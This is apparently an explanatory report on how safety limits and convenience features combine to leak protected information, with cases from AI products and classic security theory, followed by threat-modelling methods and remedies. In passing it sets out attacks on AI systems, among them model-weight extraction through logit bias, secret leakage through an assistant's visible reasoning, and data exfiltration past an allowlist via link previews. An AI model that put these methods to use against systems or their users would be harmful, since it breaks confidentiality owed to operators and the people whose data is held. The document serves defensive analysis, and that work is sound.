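| Hospital database | Refuses very small and very large groups | Users define any group | Totals for overlapping groups | One person's salary | Two totals | Random noise |
| Safari | Restricts suspected trackers | Pages load material from other domains | Whether an image loads | Sites a person has visited | A page that the person opens | Same rule for every domain |
| Encrypted chatbot | Encryption | Answers appear word by word | Size and timing of packets | Topic, sometimes wording | Access to the traffic and a trained classifier | Padding and grouping |
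| Copilot | Blocks copies of public code | Users type any prompt | Whether a suggestion appears | Whether a text is on the filter's list | A few queries per text | Approximate matching, which helps only partly |
| Model API | Shows the five likeliest tokens | Logit bias | Reported log probabilities | Width and last layer of the model | $4 to $12 for two small models | Report probabilities from before the bias |
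| Assistant with a secret | Instruction not to reveal it | Visible reasoning | Text of the reasoning | Passwords and other secrets | One message | Keep the secret out of the context |
| Assistant with an allowlist | Only approved destinations | Automatic images and link previews | Requests reaching an outside server | Emails and files | One email | Close the forwarding route |

The effort or money an attack takes doesn't indicate how serious the leak is. One email was enough to extract a company's documents from Microsoft's assistant, while it cost $12 to extract the last layer of a small model that OpenAI has since deprecated.

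### Three conditions for a leak

In every row, some behaviour of the system depends on protected information, a feature lets an outsider see that behaviour or trigger it repeatedly, and the outsider isn't entitled to the information. If any one of these is missing, there is no leak. Safari now blocks cookies from every other domain by default, so the blocking no longer depends on anyone's browsing. If the clinic's website locked accounts silently, its behaviour would still depend on who was a patient, but a stranger couldn't see the difference. Copilot shows programmers when a suggestion matches public code, which they are entitled to know.

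Streaming and logit bias contribute to leaks in different ways. Streaming mainly makes a chatbot's behaviour more visible, because an eavesdropper sees hundreds of packet sizes instead of one. Logit bias mainly lets an outsider repeat queries to an API until they have worked through the whole vocabulary, and each response looks harmless on its own.

Whether someone is allowed to see information depends on who they are and sometimes on the date. A developer testing an assistant is allowed to read a reasoning trace that a user without the password is not allowed to see. Code that was public last year may now be confidential, even though Copilot's index still contains it.

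These conditions apply to side channels in general, and none of them requires a safety limit. The cases differ most in what the limit contributed to the leak.

### Removing the limit, then the feature

We can separate what the limit and the feature each contribute to the leak by working out what the outsider could learn if only the limit were removed, and then if only the feature were removed.

Removing Copilot's filter stops the leak. No suggestion would disappear because of a match, so an attacker would have only the weak evidence the model itself provides. The simulation with private keys shows this most clearly, because everything the attacker recovered came from the filter's decisions. Removing a convenience feature is harder. Removing the switch that turns the filter off would not be enough, since Debenedetti and colleagues point out that their full attack works without it. Stopping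 users from typing their own prompts would be enough, but it would leave hardly anything of the product.

Safari's tracking protection was also the source of the leak, at least for most observers, because without it there would have been no list of domains for a website to test. But it did help against a company whose adverts appeared on thousands of sites. Without the protection, that company would again have received its cookies and full page addresses.

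Reporting only the five most likely tokens slowed the attack but didn't prevent it. An API that reported all 100,000 log probabilities would reveal in one query what otherwise took 25,000. Removing logit bias stops the attack. Similarly, encryption kept an eavesdropper from simply reading the conversation, but they would have learned far less without streaming. The allowlist kept the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, and without the Teams preview service, that particular request would not have reached the server.

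The hospital's rule on group size also still allowed leaks, but the query auditor that was meant to prevent them is an awkward case. In the example with three numbers, the auditor's refusal exposed *c*, but the true answer would have exposed *c* too, so removing the auditor would not have protected anybody.

When an assistant holds a secret, the instruction to protect it can both prevent leaks and cause them. Without an instruction to keep a password private, anyone can ask for the password. But models told to protect a number leaked information about it by avoiding writing it. The researchers who found this came close to running the removal test when they compared protected numbers with unprotected ones. Displaying the model's reasoning creates another way for a secret to leak, which the product can remove by hiding the reasoning. ChatGPT's list of forbidden names was a clearer example of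 a limit causing a leak, because without the filter no error message would have shown which names were on the list.

The block on internet connections in ChatGPT's code environment also had mixed effects, though milder ones. It blocked most of the ways data could leave but made the approval step less reliable.

Debenedetti and colleagues use a similar comparison to define a privacy side channel. The attacker must learn significantly more from the whole system than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. Copilot's filter meets that definition, but the limit on log probabilities doesn't, because the model without the limit would reveal more. A designer who used this definition would find protections that increase leakage but miss those that don't reduce it enough.

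The same test appears in research on groups of AI agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of such groups in *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* and concluded that a failure in a group is not evidence that the group caused it. They propose removing the connection between the agents and checking for the failure again. If the failure is unchanged, the fault was in a single agent. If it becomes weaker, the connection amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination created it. By that measure, streaming amplifies what an eavesdropper can learn, while the Teams preview and the allowlist created a leak together. The test doesn't fit some failures, such as collusion, which has no meaning without a connection between the agents.

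They also warn that several aspects of a system tend to change together, which makes a clean comparison difficult. In Copilot, for example, a subscriber who turns the filter off also turns code referencing on, so comparing the two settings doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) precisely defines what it means for one person's actions to reveal nothing to another, and calls this *noninterference*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

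To check this, take any sequence of commands *w*, and let *w*′ be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. If out(*w*) is what a member of the second group sees at the end, noninterference requires

out(*w*) = out(*w*′)

for every possible *w*. The definition can also apply to particular commands instead of everything a group does.

The clinic's login page fails the definition. Let *w* be "the neighbour opens an account, then the stranger tries five wrong passwords". The stranger sees the lock message after *w*, but sees "wrong email address or password" if the neighbour's command is deleted. The definition isn't specific to locks or messages, so it applies to the whole website and doesn't depend on anybody having thought of this attack.

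Goguen and Meseguer's example is a file that a certain user must never learn about. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system must always report to that user that it doesn't exist, whatever other people have since created, changed or deleted. An "access denied" message would break this rule if it appeared only when the file existed.

They deliberately left out the problem of a person using logic or statistics to work out unauthorised information from information that the person is authorised to have. The hospital database has this problem. Every salary affects some total, so a database that met the strict definition could not publish any totals. Differential privacy relaxes the requirement, though with ε set to zero it would be just as strict, because no record could change the probability of any answer.

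### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Connecting parts that each pass the noninterference test does not always produce a safe system. Daryl McCullough, a researcher at the American company Odyssey Research Associates, studied when it does in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). He later helped write a report for a US Air Force laboratory that contains a small example where it does not.

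Goguen and Meseguer considered only systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Real systems are often less predictable, so *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) uses a broader condition called deducibility security. Under this condition, nothing a public observer sees lets them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

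Suppose machine A receives secret signals and sends secret signals of its own at unpredictable times. When it stops, it publicly signals that it has stopped, then outputs "odd" or "even" for the total number of secret signals it has received and sent. A is secure because it could always have sent one more secret signal and changed the result, so the result reveals nothing about the signals it received. Machine B is also secure and works the same way, except that it stops when another machine signals it to.

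When the two machines are connected, A's secret signals go to B, B's go to A, and A tells B when to stop. If they exchange three secret signals, each machine counts three and announces "odd". If somebody outside also sends A one secret signal before it stops, A counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". A public listener who hears them disagree knows that at least one secret signal came from outside.

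The machines' own signals acted like random noise, hiding how many signals came from elsewhere. Once both machines count the same noise, comparing their announcements cancels it, just as the hospital colleague's subtraction removed the 30 added men.

The listener learns only one bit, whether the number of outside signals was odd or even. However, Brackin and colleagues warn that it isn't difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

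The example is more discouraging than the seven cases in one respect. Somebody checked each machine against the full security requirement and each one met it, whereas nobody at the clinic checked whether strangers could identify patients.

### What later work restored

*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a remedy, a stricter requirement called *restrictiveness*. A system built entirely from restrictive parts is also restrictive. Roughly, a secret signal must not change how a part responds to the public signal that follows. Machine B breaks this rule. If a secret signal arrives just before the order to stop, B has no time to send another signal to disguise it, so B's announcement changes.

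Designers who use restrictiveness can check the parts separately and still trust the whole, but they must reject some parts that would be secure alone. They also have to describe each part as a machine with defined states and signals, and divide those states into public and secret information. That is hard for an assistant with a secret in its context, because everything in the context can affect every word it writes.

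Another solution restricts the connections. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when the parts are connected without feedback, meaning that signals never travel back to where they came from. In the example, if B sent its secret signals somewhere other than A, one of those signals could cause the machines to disagree. The listener could then no longer conclude from a disagreement that a signal had come from outside. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a method for connecting parts safely when feedback is necessary.

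Practical tools still have this problem. Several programs for checking software, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, enforce a condition that ignores leaks that come only from whether a program keeps making progress. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs that meet this condition can be insecure when they run side by side and each keeps getting its turn. For example, if one program freezes whenever a secret bit is 1 and otherwise sends a public message, a second program that is still running can report whether the message arrived, which reveals the bit.

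A related paper, *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), claims that AI agents proven safe individually can behave unsafely as a group. It defines safety as never running a dangerous program, so the claim doesn't directly concern leaks. Its result about lists of approved tools is closer to the allowlist cases. If an approved tool can run any program it receives as data, an agent can use only approved tools and still run a forbidden program. Similarly, the Teams preview service was on the allowlist but could be used to reach web addresses that weren't.

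### When two protections clash

Two protections can also cause a leak without a convenience feature. Some image classifiers keep a record of every user's uploads to catch attackers who submit many slightly altered versions of one picture. The record covers all users together because an attacker can open several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this lets anyone check what other people have uploaded. If the system rejects a picture, somebody has probably submitted a similar one before. In a test with 1,000 pictures that simulated users had uploaded and 1,000 that they hadn't, this method identified every picture correctly. Keeping a separate record for each user would prevent the leak, but an attacker with many accounts could then avoid detection.

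The hospital's auditor has the same weakness if it treats all users as a single user. A researcher who gets an unexpected refusal can infer that someone else has asked a related question.

The most striking clash is between differential privacy and removing duplicates from training data, even though using both seems to add protection and earlier research had recommended it. Developers remove duplicates partly because models are much more likely to memorise text or images that appear repeatedly. Differentially private training limits the influence of each example by adding noise to every training step.

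Removing duplicates makes one person's data affect what happens to another's. Suppose a developer deletes every picture that has a copy elsewhere in the collection. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain photograph is in there can contribute a copy with a wrong label. If the original is present, the developer deletes both; otherwise, the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker then only has to test whether the model learned it.

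Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on models trained without differential privacy, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the attack detected 98 percent of the target images that were in the training data. When the developer left duplicates in place, the best comparison attack, which also planted images, detected only 6.3 percent. This comparison amounts to a removal test and shows that removing duplicates caused most of the leak.

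Many developers group near-matching pictures and keep one from each group, which makes a single planted copy less useful. The attacker can instead plant many pictures that each match the target but not one another. The software in the experiment treated two pictures as duplicates if their similarity score was at least 0.9. The researchers designed pictures to score 0.9 against the target and 0.9², or 0.81, against each other. If the target is absent, the software finds no duplicates among the planted pictures and keeps them all. If the target is present, the software groups them all with it and keeps only one picture from the group.

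To test the effect on differential privacy, the researchers planted 256 such pictures around one randomly chosen target. They removed near duplicates, then trained 128 models with differential privacy, some on data that had included the target and some on data that hadn't. They then attacked the finished models to get a lower bound on the real ε of the whole process.

| Stated ε | Largest change in probability it allows | Real ε, at least | Corresponding change |
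|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 7.5 | 1,800 times |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 17 | 24 million times |
| 3 | 20 times | 22 | 3.6 billion times |

(The version of differential privacy they used also allows a small exception, with a probability of about one in 100,000.)

The private training worked as designed. Its guarantee covers two collections that differ by one example, but by the time training began, the presence or absence of one photograph had changed 256 examples. In the basic form of differential privacy, a change of *k* examples can alter the probability of a result by a factor of up to

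*e*^(*k*ε),

so the stated ε of 1 allows a real value as high as 256.

The exact lower bounds on ε call for some caution because the higher ones must depend partly on assumptions about how the attack's scores are distributed. Even if the attack never made a mistake, counting its successes in 128 models could establish an ε of only about 3 or 4 at the usual level of confidence. The experiment also used one target, a small set of images and an attacker able to plant hundreds of pictures. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the measurements. Once one person's photograph can change 256 training examples, a guarantee calculated for one example no longer applies to that person.

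Debenedetti and colleagues nevertheless recommend removing duplicates, and the same formula explains why. If a patient's letter appears ten times in the data and ε is 1, the guarantee for that patient weakens to an ε of 10, which allows a change by a factor of about 22,000. This happens without an attacker, and repeated material is common in data collected from the internet. Removing duplicates protects many people from this ordinary risk but exposes a few to deliberate attacks. The researchers judged the ordinary risk far too serious to accept, and hoped for new ways to remove duplicates without enabling those attacks. Meanwhile, a developer who wants to state an accurate ε has to calculate it from the data as first collected, counting the removal of duplicates as part of the process.

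## Finding such combinations during threat modelling

The attack with planted photographs worked because a developer removed duplicates and then trained the model privately, although each step looked sound alone. Designers can look for such combinations during *threat modelling*, the structured search for ways in which a system could fail or people could misuse it. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the process as four questions, taken from the security specialist Adam Shostack. A team asks what it is building, what can go wrong (which includes combined leaks), what to do about it, and whether it did the job well enough.

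### Crossing limits with features

To look for combined leaks, a team can take each safety limit together with each convenience feature:

1. List the protected information and, for each item, the people who shouldn't learn it.
2. List the safety limits. For each one, write down what its decision depends on and who can notice that decision.
3. List the convenience features, including those that come with other companies' services.
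4. Take every limit with every feature. Ask whether the feature reveals the limit's decision, lets someone repeat it with new inputs, batches many inputs into one decision, lets someone compare two versions of the result, or reroutes information around the limit.
5. Rank the leaks by how much an outsider learns from each query and how many queries the system allows.
6. Return to step 4 whenever somebody adds a feature or a limit.

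All five effects in step 4 appear in the earlier cases: revealing (the clinic's lock message), repeating (logit bias), batching (a long list of names pasted into ChatGPT), comparing (the switch on Copilot's filter) and rerouting (the Teams preview service).

The procedure starts with protected information because, as at the clinic, the requirement that fails may not belong to any single part. Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction: the security threat from within software systems*, give an example from email. A group address forwards each message to all its members, and one member has switched on an automatic reply. The reply goes to the group address, which forwards it to everyone, including the absent member, whose mailbox replies again. Both features work as their designers intended, but together they keep the messages going indefinitely. The paper proposes using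 methods for finding feature interactions to look for security flaws.

### A company assistant with six limits and ten features

Suppose a large company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from internal documents. The assistant has six safety limits:

| Safety limit | What its decision depends on | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Search leaves out documents that the employee may not open | Which documents exist and who may open them | Anyone who searches |
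| The assistant won't discuss unannounced plans | The plans listed in its instructions | Anyone who asks |
| Pay statistics must cover at least five people | Who belongs to the group | Anyone who requests a statistic |
| A filter removes customers' card numbers from answers | The text of the answer | Anyone who reads the answer |
| The assistant may contact only approved websites | The address it tries to contact | The employee and the website's owner |
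| Each employee may ask 50 questions a day | How many the employee has already asked | That employee |

The ten convenience features are a notice that search has withheld some results, questions about a pasted list, saved searches that run every hour, suggestions while typing, streamed answers, explanations for refusals, memory of earlier conversations, link previews, pay charts for any group of staff, and summaries that the assistant emails to colleagues.

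Six limits and ten features make 60 pairs, some of which repeat familiar leaks. For example, an employee who can chart the pay of any group can get around the minimum group size by subtraction, as at the hospital. Link previews could send data out despite the list of approved websites, as in EchoLeak.

The search notice is easier to overlook. It is there so that employees who need a document know to ask for access. But suppose the company secretly plans to buy one of 1,000 firms, and that firm is the only one with restricted documents. An employee who searches for the firms one at a time will get the notice only for the target, after about 500 searches on average.

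The employee can paste in a list of 500 of the 1,000 firms and ask for documents about any of them. The notice appears only if the target is on the list, so the answer rules out half the firms. By repeating this with half of the remaining firms each time, the employee finds the target in ten questions.

The fast search needs both features. Without the notice, the employee gets the same results whether or not the target is on the list, and the search takes about 500 queries if there is no list. A review of the 60 pairs would therefore find the leak but underestimate it. Combining each of the six limits with each of the 45 pairs of features gives 270 larger combinations, one of which allows the ten-question search.

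### Ranking the leaks and reviewing new features

Identifying one firm in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Over a whole search, asking firm by firm yields an average of about 0.02 bits per question, while each question about half the remaining firms yields about one bit. The time an employee needs is roughly

days = bits needed / (bits per question × questions per day).

At 50 questions a day, asking firm by firm takes about ten days. Asking about lists takes a fifth of a day's allowance, so the employee could finish in one sitting and the daily limit would have almost no effect. The reviewer still has to judge the harm separately.

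If the hourly runs of saved searches don't count towards the daily limit of 50 questions, an employee could save one search covering all 1,000 firms before any deal exists. The first notice would show roughly when somebody created the restricted documents, and ten more questions would identify the firm.

A real company would probably have restricted documents about other firms too, such as those it was suing. Finding each extra firm would take about ten more questions, and the employee would then have to guess which one the company planned to buy. This would make the attack less reliable, but a shortlist of five firms could still be worth a lot to someone trading shares.

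An eleventh feature would add six pairs and 60 combinations of one limit with two features. The team has to check the new feature together with the old ones, because it could miss a leak by checking only the new pairs. For example, if list questions were the last of the ten features to be added, the new pair would contain the search limit and the list but not the notice, and it would look harmless.

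### What STRIDE and LINDDUN catch

Teams often do threat modelling with a checklist such as STRIDE, which began at Microsoft and has six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain that the team first draws a diagram of the system's users, programs, data stores and the data flows between them. It then works out which categories apply to each element and goes through a list of known threats for each.

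An analyst using STRIDE on the company's search would check for information disclosure and find that employees can't open restricted documents. The analyst could also record the notice as a disclosure, but would have to think of it unprompted. *Detailed Description of STRIDE and LINDDUN for E-Voting*, from the Italian research institute FBK, found this category too narrow for voting systems because it doesn't identify every kind of attack on voters' privacy. Lists of known threats also concentrate on an attacker's first step. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Trees* (2014) leaves out what an attacker could do next because including it would produce a maze of nearly identical lists. The ten-question search is one of these later steps.

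LINDDUN is a similar method for privacy, and one of its seven categories, *Detecting* (detectability in older versions), closely fits combined leaks. It means working out whether information about a person exists, without necessarily reading it. Wuyts (2023), in *Privacy threat modeling*, lists three sources of such clues: observed communication, an application's side effects, and a system's responses. These would cover the sizes of encrypted packets, Safari's shortened referrers and the clinic's lock message. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a guide for web developers, includes the question "Does the login reveal if a user exists?" A reviewer who asked that about the clinic's website would probably have found the leak.

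The company could still overlook the planned purchase, even with both methods available. LINDDUN deals with threats to people whose data a system holds. A secret about a firm isn't personal data, so the company might see no reason to use LINDDUN. STRIDE covers business secrets but has no category for detecting that something exists. The simplest solution is to ask LINDDUN's question about detection for every item of protected information.

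Both methods can also separate things that an attacker would combine. In its original form, LINDDUN examines each element of the diagram separately. Sion, Wuyts and colleagues point out in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* that an analyst may then miss threats at an element with several connections. For example, a database might return details that identify the people in it, but the queries it receives can also identify the person asking. An analyst thinking only about the database's contents may never consider the queries.

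Sion and colleagues propose examining a source, a data flow and a destination together. This helps because whether a threat exists often depends on the direction of the flow. For example, a database that never responds can't reveal whether it holds a record. However, the employee's list goes to the search service and the notice comes back, so an analyst would normally examine them as two interactions. The return flow shows that there is a leak, but the analyst also needs the outgoing flow to see that ten questions are enough. EchoLeak would be divided in the same way, because the browser contacted Teams and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. *Question 2*, a worked example from NIST, the American standards institute, likewise examines nine segments of a data flow one at a time.

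The quality of the diagram matters too. A designer might draw the search results as a flow and leave out the notice, the error messages and the delay. *TRACE* (2026), which compares methods of threat modelling, lists dependence on the diagram as a known weakness of STRIDE, along with producing too many threats for complicated systems and having no built-in way to rank them.

### Starting from losses in a calendar agent

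System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the harm rather than the components. Engineers in fields such as aviation use it to find dangerous interactions between components that may all be working properly. Doshi and colleagues adapted it to AI agents. Their example is the agent that reveals a medical appointment while telling colleagues that a meeting has moved.

Threat modelling begins with a list of the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is that private information gets out. The colleagues value prompt news, so another is that they hear about a change too late. The next step is to find behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email, and decide which losses are serious enough to prevent.

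This produces two requirements. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify the other attendees. The notification emails must contain only the essential details of the event and leave out private reasons for the change, unless the user has authorised sharing them. The first requirement preserves a convenience and the second protects information, so the team has to consider them together from the start.

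Requirements in ordinary language are too vague for software to enforce, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into two precise rules:

- All details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- Immediately after every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each person attending.

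The rule on privacy depends on data labels. A label such as "private" stays with a piece of data and passes to anything the agent makes from it, a technique known as information-flow control. Agents often connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that currently makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Software outside the agent would intercept each action and use the labels to block it, require it, allow it automatically or ask the user to confirm it. For example, the software could ask the user when a tool marks an item as "unsure".

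The rules can still conflict. Under one cautious option in the paper, the agent may not send email after it has listed the calendar events. But if it has to list the events to find a clash, it could then never send the notifications the second rule requires. Alternatives include hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email and having it use approved templates.

### Checking the rules in Alloy

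Doshi and colleagues tested their approach with Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. They described the tools, messages and labels, then defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that shouldn't have it. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps, up to a chosen size, for a leak.

Without any rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees. Checking that these tasks still work matters because an agent that never sends email would also pass a test for leaks.

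The check is bounded, so it cannot detect a leak that needs a longer sequence than the analyser examined. It also covers a description of the agent rather than a working product, and depends on the labels being right. Doshi and colleagues plan to build software that enforces the rules and to test it with real tools.

A more basic gap is that missing data can also reveal information. If the agent normally explains why a meeting has moved ("clash with the budget review") and gives no explanation only when the reason is private, colleagues will soon learn that a missing explanation means a private reason. The email contains no private data, so it passes the check unless whoever writes the Alloy model treats the missing explanation as information derived from the appointment. Checking the privacy rule together with the habit of giving reasons would expose the problem, because the habit makes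 it noticeable when the rule has applied.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent leaves out a protected fact but includes enough context for the recipient to deduce it. According to the paper, filters have particular trouble with this because the agent may never send the sensitive data itself. The paper's system therefore has a model predict, before the agent acts, what each recipient could work out from the message and from what they already know.

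They tested it on 986 sequences of everyday tasks, such as sending emails and arranging meetings. With six models, it raised the share of sequences that the agent completed without a detected privacy violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. However, language models wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so the judges may have missed subtle inferences for the same reasons the agents did.

### When everything becomes confidential

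Labels create a problem called *label creep*. If the company's assistant reads one document about the planned purchase, everything it writes afterwards may inherit the "private" label, including an unrelated summary of the holiday rules. The software may then stop the assistant from sending harmless work.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in teams of agents that pass results to one another. They generated thousands of random tasks and measured how many of the agents' actions either introduced a sensitive label or took place under one. The simulation used no language model, so it shows how labels spread but not how well any real agent works.

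In one test, five agents shared 20-step tasks in which four steps involved sensitive data. When all messages went through a central coordinator, the share of affected steps was about five percentage points higher than when agents contacted each other directly, because the coordinator picked up labels from every message it passed on. Using more agents reduced the problem, and giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them could also help. But more agents need more supervision. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190.

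None of these designs prevented label creep completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. An obvious way is to ask the user each time, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention when they receive too many requests.

A system of labels is also a new safety limit, and its decisions depend on protected information. If the assistant refuses to email a summary of the holiday rules, the employee can infer that something confidential was in its context. It would be the company's seventh limit and would add ten pairs to check.

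### Do these methods find real faults?

The limited evidence suggests that analysts miss many threats. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students use STRIDE on a system for publishing digital newspapers. The researchers concluded that the method was fairly easy to learn but took a lot of time, and that many threats went undetected. Experienced analysts might do better.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The study found no difference in productivity. This is a reason for the company to start with the planned purchase and other secrets that would be damaging if leaked, instead of waiting until step 5 to set priorities.

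Evidence on privacy methods is scarcer. Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, note that few studies describe how these methods are used in practice. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says that STPA is held back by its cost, not its value, but this is a judgement about the field rather than a count of the faults analysts found. Doshi and colleagues' check did find leaks, but in a model they had built around a leak they already knew about.

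No trial has tested the crossing procedure either. It would identify the Teams preview service and the switch on Copilot's filter, but its five effects are based on those cases, so those cases can't be used to test it. A fair trial would hide several combined leaks in an unfamiliar system and compare teams using the procedure with teams using LINDDUN alone.

A pilot study provides better evidence that ordinary testing isn't enough. Staab and colleagues gave an AI agent 39 sequences of tasks and found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps. In 67 of those failures, the agent had done what the user asked, so a tester who checked only whether the work got done would have missed them.

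Agents also did much worse when tested on whole sequences than on single steps. In the main experiment, agents without the new protection avoided leaks in 68 to 90 percent of steps, depending on the model, but in only 13 to 53 percent of complete sequences. Sequences had about six steps, and if leaks at each step were independent, agents would avoid leaks in roughly 10 to 51 percent of sequences. The gap therefore isn't evidence that the steps combined to cause new leaks.

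### Are there too many combinations to check?

The company's 60 pairs would take ten hours at ten minutes each, and its 270 larger combinations would take another 45 hours. That is manageable, but real systems are bigger, and their owners may not know what limits the systems contain.

*The Security Feature Location Problem* (Hermann, Berger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Traccar, an open-source GPS tracking program. The code for its permission check, which looks like a single limit, is in 66 places across 24 files. A reviewer working from a simple list won't notice if one of those places is missing or behaves differently.

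In a larger study, *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) spent about six months examining nine large Java systems by hand. They found 561 security features, often scattered through the code and tangled with one another. Each system had 23 kinds of security feature on average, though some of these, such as logging, aren't safety limits. A system with 23 limits and 40 convenience features would have 920 pairs of one limit and one feature, and 17,940 combinations of one limit with two features. Checking the larger combinations at ten minutes each would take almost 3,000 hours.

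A team can rule out many of these combinations without examining each one. A leak requires an outsider to observe behaviour that depends on information they aren't entitled to. The company's daily limit depends only on the employee's own questions, so its decisions reveal nothing new to the employee, and dropping it leaves 225 of the 270 larger combinations. The team can also ignore any combination in which neither feature exposes the limit's decision. If three of the ten features expose the decision for each remaining limit, 120 combinations are left, which would take about 20 hours to examine.

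This shortcut could miss a leak that needs two features, neither of which exposes anything alone, as with call return and itemised telephone bills. The team should therefore also keep any feature that uses protected information, even if it doesn't display it. Call return would have stayed on the list because the exchange had to read the caller's number to return the call.

Language models could do some of the remaining work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that uses a language model for STPA. It also applies STPA to the tool itself, because software that people rely on to find hazards is relevant to safety. A reviewer who relies on such a tool to rule out thousands of combinations needs to know how often it rules out one that leaks information.

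The team can also test the whole system for noninterference in Goguen and Meseguer's sense without listing any combinations. The company would make two test copies of the assistant, one with the documents about the planned purchase and one without. A tester would log in to each as an ordinary employee, ask the same questions, and compare the answers, notices, delays and message sizes. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so the tester would have to repeat many of the questions to tell a leak from chance variation.

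The tester has a much easier job than an attacker because the tester already knows the secret. One search for all 1,000 firms would produce the notice on the first copy and not on the second, which would prove there is a leak even if nobody had considered how lists and notices combine. But the comparison covers only what the tester tries. If the script never includes a saved search, the test won't show that an employee could use one to learn when the deal began.

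## Choosing a remedy and counting its cost

Closing a combined leak usually makes a system less useful to somebody, often to people who had nothing to do with the leak. In the threat-modelling example, the company assistant's search displays a notice when it withholds documents, and employees can ask about a pasted list of firms. Together, these features let an employee work out in ten questions which of 1,000 firms the company secretly plans to buy. The company could try seven kinds of remedy, which differ in how they affect the assistant's usefulness.

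### Seven remedies for one leak

The company could display the notice under every search. Its appearance would then not depend on the secret, so employees would learn nothing from it. This works well when a cruder rule is still useful, as with Safari's cookie blocking. It fails if some other part of the system still depends on the secret. For example, employees who see the notice may ask the records office for access. If the office replies "no such documents" for 999 firms and "request denied" for one, its replies leak the same secret. Another drawback is that a permanent notice can't show honest employees when a request is worth making.

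The records office could instead make every outcome look the same. It would send everyone the same reply, "we will contact you if we can give you anything further", and then write only to people entitled to the documents. The office still uses the secret to decide, so everything visible about its decision has to match, including the timing. If it replies in a minute when there is nothing to consider and in two days when there is, the delay reveals that there was something to consider, even though the wording is identical.

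Login pages have the same problem. A page can reveal whether a username exists through its error message, title, contents, headers or redirects, according to the documentation for ZAP, a tool that tests websites for security faults. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a widely used guide for web developers, describes another leak, through response time. A site may reject an unknown username at once but run a slow calculation on the password when the username exists. The remedy is to run the calculation in both cases, which uses a little more of the operator's computing time.

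Hiding a difference can also make a model much larger. Carlini and colleagues considered concealing a model's width by adding another layer at the end, with more inputs than there are tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer would need over ten billion weights.

A less disruptive remedy is to keep both features but leave the notice out of any answer about more than one firm. Few employees need both at once, so few would lose anything. However, an employee could still ask about one firm at a time, which takes about 500 questions on average. The ban also has to cover every way of asking about a group, because a question about "all firms based in Ohio" gets the same kind of answer as a pasted list.

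The company could add noise by sometimes displaying the notice when the search has withheld nothing. If it did this at random in a fifth of such searches, an employee could repeat each question until an answer came back without the notice, or until five in a row had included it. Five false notices in a row would occur only about once in 3,000 times. The attack would take about 31 questions on average instead of ten, still fewer than the daily allowance of 50.

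Noise works better when honest users want totals for large groups and the operator limits repeated queries. Padding helps most when an eavesdropper sees each message only once. The drawbacks affect many people, through less accurate statistics, extra network traffic or, in this case, false notices that waste employees' time.

A limit on queries works best when each answer reveals little. Cutting the allowance from 50 questions a day to five would lengthen a search that asks about one firm at a time from about ten days to 100. A search that asks about lists of firms would still finish on the second day, and ten colleagues could complete it with one question each. The lower limit would also restrict honest users, especially those who ask the most questions.

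A component that answers questions can't leak a secret it has no access to, even when nobody has anticipated the question. If the company stored the purchase documents where the assistant couldn't search, the assistant's notices and delays couldn't depend on them. This fails if the information also appears somewhere the assistant can search, perhaps in an attachment to an ordinary email or an expense claim for a flight to the target's head office. The team working on the purchase would be most affected, because it would lose the assistant's help with those documents.

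Dropping the notice would also stop the leak, provided that no other feature gives the same clue, but everyone who found the notice useful would lose it. Carlini and colleagues point out that some researchers use logit bias to imitate the effects of further training, so removing logit bias would affect people with no interest in stealing a model. They also warn that other settings, such as those that control how randomly the model chooses its words, might leak logits.

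### A short decision guide

A team that has found a combined leak can work through the remedies in this order:

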